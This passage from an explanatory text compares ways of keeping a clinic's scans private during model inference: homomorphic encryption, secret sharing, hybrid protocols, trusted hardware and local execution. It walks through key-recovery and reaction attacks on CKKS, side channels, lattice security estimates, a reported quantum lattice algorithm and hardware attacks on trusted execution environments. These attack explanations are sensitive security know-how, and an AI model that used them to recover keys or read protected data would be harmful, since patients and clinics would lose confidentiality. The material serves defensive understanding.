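HE-OFT suits a small group of organisations that know one another, ask a limited number of questions and can wait minutes for each answer. Several hospitals could use it for second opinions on difficult cases if they found a server operator they all trusted to follow the protocol. Neither design suits an open public service, because anyone could open enough accounts to collect 12,000 labels, and encrypting the model would not have kept it secret.

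## How secure is the encryption itself?

All these designs assume that nobody can decrypt the data without the secret key. A client can unknowingly reveal its key by sharing results. The designer may also have chosen parameters that are too small, or someone may find a faster way to solve the noisy equations that hide the data.

### How a shared result can reveal the key

Semantic security, the basic guarantee, applies only to attackers who never see a decrypted result. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that anyone who has a CKKS ciphertext and its exact decryption can often work out the secret key.

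The toy scheme with the key (3, 5) shows how. One of its ciphertexts was a = (27, 15) and b = 3, so the hidden value is 3 − (27s₁ + 15s₂) modulo 101, where s₁ and s₂ are the secret numbers. CKKS leaves the error in the result, so the client gets 4.9 instead of 5. If the client publishes 4.9, the server knows that the hidden value was exactly 49, and therefore that

27s₁ + 15s₂ = 3 − 49 = 55 (modulo 101).

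This equation contains no error. Another ciphertext, a = (7, 11) and b = 97, decrypts to 2.1, which gives 7s₁ + 11s₂ = 76. The two equations have only one solution, (s₁, s₂) = (3, 5). If the client had published the rounded answers, 5 and 2, each equation would still have contained an unknown error.

With ring-LWE, a single decrypted result can be enough to recover the secret key, because a ciphertext with 16,384 coefficients gives 16,384 equations in as many unknowns. Li and Micciancio recovered keys from four widely used software libraries after ordinary computations such as averages and variances. Assuming a semi-honest server doesn't rule out the attack, because the attacker follows the protocol throughout.

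In ordinary encrypted inference, the cloud company has the ciphertexts but only the clinic sees the scores, so the attack fails if the clinic keeps the scores private. If the clinic copies a score, with all its decimals, into a file that the company can read, the company may be able to decrypt every scan the clinic has encrypted under the same key. The risk is greater in designs that give decrypted results to a party that also has the ciphertexts. When a clinic runs an encrypted head and the hospital decrypts the score for it, the clinic has both the ciphertext and the result. In federated learning, the server that adds up the encrypted updates usually also receives the decrypted total.

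The remedy is to add random noise to a result before anyone else sees it, which makes the equations approximate again. The noise has to be much larger than the error it hides. If a result has 22 bits of precision, noise a thousand times as large as the error removes about 10 of them and leaves three or four decimal digits, which is plenty for a diagnosis.

It's harder to say how much noise is enough. In 2022, Li, Micciancio and two colleagues proved that the noise has to match the largest error the computation could produce, because noise fitted to the error in a particular ciphertext can itself leak information. Average errors are also a poor guide. If a server adds 10,000 ciphertexts with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the total error is about 100 times as large as a single one. If it adds the same ciphertext 10,000 times, the total error is 10,000 times as large, and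 noise chosen for the first case may not hide it. In 2024, Qian Guo and others recovered a key from a single shared result in the library OpenFHE, which based its added noise on average errors.

BFV, BGV and TFHE round their errors away, so for a time they seemed immune. Jung Hee Cheon and others showed in 2024 that they are immune only if decryption almost never fails. In the toy scheme, three encryptions of 1, each with an error of +2, added up to 4 instead of 3. Someone who knows the right answer is 3 can tell that the errors came to at least 5, and enough facts of this kind determine the key. Many implementations had allowed occasional failures because that made them faster.

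### Why can the server change what it can't read?

Because homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertexts, it also lets a dishonest server alter a diagnosis. Ordinary encrypted messages carry a tag that exposes any alteration, but here, rejecting every altered ciphertext would also mean rejecting the server's legitimate results.

A server that can observe what happens after decryption can use made-up ciphertexts to find the key. To find s₁ in the toy scheme, it sends the client a = (1, 0) and b = 7 as if they were a real result. The client computes 7 − 3 = 4, divides by 10 and rounds 0.4 down to 0. Next time, the server sends b = 8, and the client rounds 0.5 up to 1. The answer changes to 1 when b − s₁ reaches 5, so the server can work out that s₁ = 8 − 5 = 3.

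The server can infer the answers from any reaction that differs between 0 and 1, such as an error message or an order for a second scan. Real secret keys often contain only the numbers −1, 0 and 1, so two reactions are enough to find each entry. The noise that protects shared CKKS results doesn't reliably stop this attack, because the server can replace the 1 in a = (1, 0) with a number large enough to make the key's effect larger than the noise.

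The bootstrapping key is an encryption of the secret key, so a server could learn the secret key directly if it returned parts of the bootstrapping key as results and saw them decrypted.

A client can protect itself by never letting the server learn anything about its results, including whether decryption went wrong. It could also require proof that the server ran the right computation for each result. The hospital would first publish a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the server would send a cryptographic proof that it had run the committed model on the clinic's ciphertext. The clinic can check the proof quickly, but producing it adds a great deal of work to an already slow computation. The proof also doesn't establish that the committed model gives good diagnoses.

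### What timing and power use reveal

Homomorphic operations don't branch on the encrypted data, so a server can't learn about a scan by timing its own calculations. But information leaks when the client uses decrypted results to save time. Suppose a classifier has 20 layers. After the eighth, the clinic decrypts a preliminary score and tells the server to stop if the diagnosis is already clear. If most healthy scans stop there, the server can guess that a scan that needs all 20 layers is probably abnormal.

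Text generation has a similar problem. The server can't read the token that marks the end of an answer, so either the client tells it when to stop, which reveals the answer's length, or the server always generates the maximum number of tokens. At the speed of Belfort's encrypted chatbot, generating the 385 tokens that fit after a full-length prompt would take almost four minutes, even for a one-word answer.

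The client's own device can also leak data. In 2022, Furkan Aydin and others measured the power consumption of a chip while it encrypted a message with an old version of SEAL, Microsoft's homomorphic encryption library. The power consumption varied with the random errors the chip was generating, and one measurement was enough to recover the message with very little further searching. An attacker would need to get close to the device, so this is a greater concern for cameras and sensors than for computers in a locked office.

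### How do designers choose a security level?

A security level of 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. This figure is an estimate, since nobody has proved that no faster attack exists.

The main attacks on LWE treat it as a geometry problem on a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Without the errors, the b values in a set of LWE equations would form one point on this grid. The errors move that point slightly off the grid, and an attacker who finds the nearest grid point learns the errors and can solve for the key. Finding that point is easy in two dimensions but extremely slow in thousands.

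Attackers simplify their description of the grid one block at a time, and the number of steps they need depends mainly on the block size, β. With a method from 2016, each block takes roughly 2^(0.292β) steps, so 128-bit security requires parameters that force the attacker to use blocks of about 440. Even a small improvement from 0.292 to 0.265, a figure researchers have used for quantum computers, would reduce the security of the same parameters to about 116 bits.

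A program called the lattice estimator, begun by Martin Albrecht and others, estimates how much computation known attacks would need for a given secret length, modulus and error size. Standards groups publish tables so that developers don't have to do these calculations themselves. For a secret of 16,384 numbers at the 128-bit security level, a 2018 community standard allowed a modulus of up to 438 bits. The newer guidelines by Bossuat and colleagues allow 430 bits, only about 2% fewer. This stability is reassuring, but a few years of it can't rule out a completely new kind of attack.

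A larger safety margin slows the computation. In the 2018 standard, raising security from 128 to 256 bits cuts the largest modulus from 438 bits to 237, which leaves about half as much room for multiplications. The designer then has to bootstrap more often or use a longer secret.

Developers can also unknowingly choose settings that the tables don't cover. CKKS designers sometimes use sparse keys, in which nearly all the numbers are 0, because these make bootstrapping easier. But an attacker then has far fewer keys to consider, so the designer needs a separate security estimate.

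### A quantum attack on structured lattices

The tables cover only known attacks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including variants of ring-LWE and module-LWE. Anthropic also released a version of the main claims in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

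Module-LWE is a compromise between plain LWE and ring-LWE. Its secret consists of k polynomials with n coefficients each. Ring-LWE uses a single long polynomial, and plain LWE is the case where n equals 1. Two post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use module-LWE with n fixed at 256.

The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time as n grows, which is slower than any fixed power of n but much faster than exponential. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)⁴). At n = 256, these are about 2⁷⁷ and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, so the old attack is far faster. The new one overtakes it only when n reaches about 400,000, where both would need around 2¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" when it is faster only on inputs too large to use in practice.

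The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, used the same word for Anthropic's algorithm. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports the group's assessment that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of that standard. (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as "21000" qubits, evidently because the superscript was lost.) Cloudflare, a network security company, similarly found that at practical sizes the attack would be far slower than existing ones and would need more resources than the galaxy contains, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*.

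Anthropic tried to turn the algorithm into a practical threat and failed. But according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which the other three papers support. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. An improvement matters only if it reduces the computation needed to break the sizes people use.

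The trend is more worrying for homomorphic encryption than for the NIST standards, because the attack's advantage appears when n grows. ML-KEM gets stronger by adding polynomials and keeps n at 256, as IT-Administrator explains. CKKS and BFV normally use one polynomial, and their designers raise n to 16,384 or 65,536 to make room for a larger modulus. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ figure applies to ML-KEM, whose modulus is 3,329. A CKKS modulus can have hundreds of digits, so homomorphic encryption needs its own estimate.

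A structured scheme has been broken before. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that Gentry's 2009 homomorphic scheme, when used with the standard ring structure, is vulnerable to a polynomial-time quantum attack. That attack didn't carry over to ring-LWE, so later schemes survived it.

### Other claims from 2026

Several other results appeared in 2026, and some would have been more serious if correct. One paper claimed to break ML-KEM and three other lattice schemes. According to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026), two experts had found fatal errors in the claimed attack by late May. The quantity the attack computed was the same for every secret key used with a given public matrix, so it couldn't identify the right key.

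Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time solution to the dihedral coset problem. A quantum computer can turn LWE equations into quantum states that all conceal the same secret, and the problem is to extract that secret. A fast enough solution would break plain LWE as well as the structured versions. In August, *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM’s Foundation a New Quantum* (2026) described Simon's work as unverified and its proofs as only sketches. In October, *Beyond LWE* (2026) still called such a break counterfactual in its title.

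Slower algorithms exist for related problems, but they need more quantum states than the known conversion from LWE supplies. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), whose main result came from ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, uses a quasi-polynomial number of states, while the conversion supplies only a polynomial number. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) has the same limitation. Plain LWE is therefore safe from these algorithms for now, though a better conversion or an algorithm that needs fewer states would change that.

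IT-Administrator also mentions new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, not quantum ones, in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the details, but their joint statement says the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have nothing to do with Anthropic's lattice papers. Both companies support the US government's call for a faster move to those standards. The statement doesn't mention homomorphic encryption, but it gives no new reason to distrust CKKS, which rests on problems closely related to those behind ML-KEM, one of the NIST standards.

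### Could homomorphic encryption do without the structure?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called Anthropic's findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers* reports that he thinks the findings affect the efficient homomorphic schemes, such as BFV and CKKS, but not GSW, a very inefficient scheme based on plain LWE. He wants researchers to find other foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

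Multiplication shows why plain LWE is so inefficient. In the toy scheme, the secret has two numbers, and multiplying two ciphertexts gives six coefficients. In general, a secret of k parts gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients, so plain LWE with a secret of 16,384 numbers would give about 134 million. Ring-LWE treats its whole secret polynomial as one part, so the product has only three coefficients, each of them a polynomial.

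GSW avoids this growth by making each ciphertext a large table of numbers. With a secret of 1,000 numbers and a 30-bit modulus, one encrypted bit takes up about 113 megabytes. A CKKS ciphertext of 24 megabytes can hold 32,768 numbers.

Switching to TFHE wouldn't remove the dependence on ring-LWE. TFHE stores encrypted bits as ordinary LWE ciphertexts, but its fast bootstrapping normally relies on keys encrypted with ring-LWE.

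A module version, which uses several shorter polynomials in place of one long one, might be a compromise. A product has three parts with one polynomial, six with two, and 33,153 with 256 polynomials of 256 coefficients each. A designer could therefore shorten the polynomials a little without losing much efficiency, but shortening them to the size that ML-KEM uses would lose most of it.

### Ciphertexts that someone has kept

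An attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it when a better attack or a large quantum computer arrives. Cloudflare calls this "harvest now, decrypt later". Encrypting the original again under a new scheme doesn't protect a copy the attacker already has. Signatures are less exposed because their users can switch schemes before an attack becomes practical.

Homomorphic encryption makes ciphertexts easy to record, because the clinic sends them to the cloud company, which can keep them indefinitely. The company also holds the evaluation keys, which contain the secret key in encrypted form. If someone can break those keys in 2050, they can recover the secret key and decrypt every scan the clinic sent under it.

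How much this matters depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A request to recognise a landmark in a photograph may not matter to anyone in 20 years. A genome sequenced at birth in 2026 could still identify its owner in 2100 and reveal something about their children. CryptoPotato's *Anthropic's Quantum Algorithm Sparks Encryption Fears, But Is There Any Real Threat?* reports that Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, raised the same question about post-quantum encryption in general, although he considers it safe today.

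CIRG advises organisations to choose the "highest security level each application can support", to make schemes easy to replace, and to combine schemes based on different mathematics, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. Combining schemes works well in ordinary communication because an attacker has to break both, but it helps much less when a server has to compute on the encrypted data. The clinic can add a second layer of encryption to its CKKS ciphertext to protect it from eavesdroppers in transit, but the server has to remove that layer before it can compute. After that, only CKKS hides the scan from the cloud company.

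The clinic can limit the damage by changing its secret key regularly, so that one broken key exposes only a few months of scans. Each change requires a new set of evaluation keys, which for Belfort's chatbot would mean uploading another 45 gigabytes. The clinic can also ask the company to delete old ciphertexts, but it cannot check that every copy is gone.

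## How do shared computation and trusted hardware compare?

Homomorphic encryption is one of several ways to keep a scan private while a model processes it. The clinic could also split the scan between two servers, send it to a processor that decrypts it in a sealed-off area, or run the model on its own computer.

### Splitting a number between two servers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from data that none of them can read alone. A common version uses additive secret sharing. To share the number 5, the clinic picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and sends it to the first server. It sends 66 to the second, because 40 + 66 = 106, which is 5 modulo 101. Either share alone is a random number that leaves every possible secret equally likely.

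Suppose the clinic also splits the number 3 into the shares 90 and 14. To add the two secrets, each server adds the two shares it holds. The first gets 130, which is 29 modulo 101, and the second gets 80. These results add up to 109, which is 8 modulo 101. To multiply a secret by a public weight, each server multiplies its share by that weight.

Multiplying two secrets, x and y, takes some preparation. The servers need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. Such a set is called a Beaver triple, and neither server knows the numbers in it. The servers work out ε = x − a and δ = y − b and reveal both to each other, which is safe because a and b are random and the servers use them only once. Then

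xy = c + εb + δa + εδ.

If a is 2, b is 7 and c is 14, then ε is 3, δ is −4, and the product is 14 + 21 − 8 − 12 = 15. Each server computes this sum from its own shares of a, b and c, but only one adds the −12, so they end up with shares of 15.

One server's shares don't reveal the scan, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, so an advance in breaking lattice-based encryption wouldn't expose it. Other steps, such as preparing the triples, often rely on ordinary cryptography. But the protection depends on the servers not colluding. If they compare shares, they can add 40 and 66 to recover the secret, and the clinic would never find out. Two servers owned by the same company therefore give little protection.

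The hospital can share its weights in the same way. Neither server can then run a white-box attack on the training scans unless the two collude.

### What sharing costs

Each multiplication of two shared numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and comparisons require more messages, so network speed matters as much as processor speed. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) measured this for three sizes of BERT, using two servers with one RTX 3090 GPU each and a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

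| Model | Weights | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 4.1 s | 1.9 GB |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 69.7 s | 58.5 GB |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 199.8 s | 156.3 GB |

BERT-base takes under a second without protection. Even at full speed, the link takes 125 seconds to carry the traffic for BERT-large, and at one gigabit per second it would take about 21 minutes.

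SecureRouter saves time by sending easy inputs to a smaller model. A small network, which also runs on shares, picks the model without either server learning the input. On one test of logical inference between sentences, it chose BERT-large for 55% of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues calculated from this that the average time would fall from 199.8 to 133.9 seconds, with accuracy falling from 75.5% to 75.1%. On a grammar test, the score fell more, from 63.4 to 59.1.

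The design is also meant to keep the choice of model secret. But BERT-large takes nearly 50 times as long as BERT-tiny, so the servers' operators could presumably tell from the time and traffic which one had run, and so whether the input was easy. Making every query take equally long would hide this, but it would also remove the time saved on easy inputs.

### Combining encryption with sharing

Hybrid protocols use homomorphic encryption only for the linear layers, and the client and server compute the rest together on shares.

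To switch from homomorphic encryption to secret sharing, the server adds a random mask to the encrypted value. If the value is 21 and the mask is 60, the client decrypts 81 and keeps that as its share. The server's share is −60, so the two shares add up to 21. After the non-linear step, the client encrypts its new share and sends it to the server, which adds its own share. The result is a fresh ciphertext with little noise, so the server doesn't need to bootstrap.

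The parties can also compare shared numbers, which lets them handle values outside a polynomial's interval. FESC, a hybrid system by Zhu and colleagues, uses a polynomial to approximate the SiLU function between −4 and 4. It uses two hidden comparisons to replace the polynomial's output with 0 for inputs below that range and with the input itself for inputs above it. These replacements are close to SiLU's actual values.

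FESC is built for long documents. A transformer's attention step compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Zhu and colleagues instead used Mamba-2, which updates a running summary with each token, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the length. With 84 million weights, one A100 GPU and a one-gigabit-per-second link, the system took 4.4 minutes to classify a text of 128 tokens and 77.3 minutes for one of 2,048 tokens. The longer text required 73.8 gigabytes of traffic. On a sample of legal, scientific and patent documents, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the same model's accuracy without encryption.

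Lower bandwidth adds much more to these times than higher latency does. At 400 megabits per second, the long document took 16 minutes longer, and at 100 megabits per second, the traffic alone would take over an hour and a half. Raising the round trip from 4 to 80 milliseconds added only 1.6 minutes. The clinic has to carry this traffic itself and stay connected throughout, whereas in a two-server design it can send its shares and wait.

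For short texts, hybrids may no longer be faster than homomorphic encryption alone. The fastest hybrid that Zhu and colleagues list took 2.2 minutes to run BERT-base on 128 tokens, while TurboFHE, which uses only homomorphic encryption, has run BERT in 24.6 seconds. Hybrids also depend on an honest client, because a client that cheats during the exchanges can work out the model's weights.

### A processor that decrypts in private

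With trusted hardware, the server does decrypt the scan, but only inside a protected area that the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Engineers call this area a trusted execution environment and the approach confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe the parts in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and a clinic would use them as follows.

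1. The cloud company starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the company's own software never receives.
2. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This is called attestation.
3. The clinic checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
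4. The clinic encrypts the scan so that only the protected machine can read it.
5. The machine decrypts the scan, runs the model on readable numbers and returns an encrypted answer.

A GPU can join the protected area over an encrypted link. With trusted hardware, the decryption key for the scan is inside a chip in the cloud company's building, whereas with homomorphic encryption it never leaves the clinic. But trusted hardware also gives the clinic evidence that the server ran the right program, which homomorphic encryption alone doesn't provide.

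The arithmetic runs at full speed, so large models lose little speed overall. On a machine with eight B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that well-configured language models ran about 1% to 3% slower with protection on, and training ran 10% to 13% slower. Standard software could be 30% to 40% slower, largely because each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. With protection on, a test step with 181 commands took 2.4 times as long when the commands were sent one at a time, but only 4% longer when they were sent as a single recorded batch. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in low figures, but other measurements are similar. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs, and less with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*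 (2026) found that a larger model can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection is on.

Large companies already use this approach for chatbots. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a system for processing users' messages, and *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* reports that Meta announced private conversations with its chatbot in May 2026. Google runs its Gemini models in a similar service. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google plans to store users' context on its servers and keep the keys on users' devices, though the protected area will still briefly decrypt the data for each request. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added the technique to its business service in September (Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so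 even Cohere cannot see*, 2026). OpenAI began a closed test in November, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

### How trusted hardware has failed

Some failures come from the software around the chip. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious, that the security firm found in WhatsApp's system before its launch. In one, the server loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have added code without changing the fingerprint. Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

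A valid attestation may also come from a different machine than the one that receives the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a client's connection to a compromised machine while the client checked a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected WhatsApp's system, among others.

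Other attacks need access to the server itself. KU Leuven announced one, Battering RAM, in 2025. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describe two more.

| Attack | What it required | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to the server's motherboard and a device costing under €50 | Data protected by Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV |
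| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access, control of the server's software and equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, which let unprotected programs pass as protected ones, including in Nvidia's checks |
| DDRop (2026) | One short visit to the server, control of its software and $159 of parts | The memory of protected machines on Intel's TDX, and forged attestations for machines the attacker runs |

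Chuang and colleagues note that Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, and that Intel can't fix current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to reach. That helps against outsiders, but the cloud company controls both the building and the software, and the clinic wanted protection from that company. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government-compelled access.

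Someone who steals an attestation key can make an unprotected computer anywhere look genuine, and clinics that trust that computer will send it their scans. One response is to accept attestations only from processors known to be in secure locations, but clinics must then trust whoever vouches for the location.

### Running the model at the clinic

The clinic can avoid all this if it runs the model on its own computer. The scan then never leaves the building, there is no encryption to slow the model down, and no other company sees the output. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) describes the usual choice as either sending readable data to a server or making do with what the device can run.

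PYMNTS's *Apple, Meta Team Up to Put Big AI on Desktops* (2026) reports that Meta's largest open model can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers. When a model's weights are public, running it locally may be the simplest solution.

The hospital's classifier is a harder case, because the clinic would need its weights. Sharing them would protect today's patient but expose the patients in the training data to white-box attacks by every clinic with a copy. The hospital could encrypt the weights and let only approved hardware decrypt them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes such a standard from the company OPAQUE, and notes that the standard can't distinguish a genuine hardware key from a stolen one. Here, too, the likely attacker is the machine's owner, in this case a clinic that can open up its own server at any time.

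### Whom does the clinic have to trust?

The table compares the options from the clinic's side. In each, the clinic also has to trust its own computer.

| Method | Whom or what it trusts | Speed | Who can read the output | If that trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption scheme | 1.7 tokens a second for an 8-billion-weight model on eight B200s | The clinic | Anyone who kept the ciphertexts can read the scans |
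| Two-server sharing | The servers not to collude | About 70 seconds for BERT-base | The clinic | The servers can read the scan, and the weights if the hospital shared those |
| Hybrid protocol | The encryption scheme; the hospital also relies on an honest client | Minutes for a short text, over an hour for a long one | The clinic | The server can read the scan, or a cheating client can copy the weights |
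| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, the program and whoever can touch the server | Usually 1% to 8% slower than normal, if well configured | The clinic and the program in the protected area | An attacker can read scans as they arrive |
| The clinic's own computer | No outside company during use | Normal, if the computer is powerful enough | The clinic | An intruder gets both the scans and the weights |

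The failures also differ in timing. Recorded ciphertexts stay at risk for as long as someone keeps them. So do shares, because two servers could collude years later. A new attack on trusted hardware can't recover memory that the machine wiped long ago, although an eavesdropper may have recorded the encrypted scan on its way to the machine. This favours trusted hardware for data that stays sensitive for decades, but the risk remains that somebody has already tampered with the server.

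None of these methods limits what someone can learn about the training data from the released output. The clinic receives the same scores in every case and can use them for the same black-box attacks.

Trusted hardware makes some defences on the output much faster. The program in the protected area can read the queries and scores, so it can return only the label in almost no extra time, whereas one homomorphic system took over seven minutes. It can also classify many noisy copies of an image and take a vote, or look for a stream of nearly identical faces. OpenAI already checks some business customers' requests for signs of abuse without keeping their data, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*. The hospital would have to build such checks into the program before the processor fingerprints it, so that clinics could see what the program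 does with their scans.
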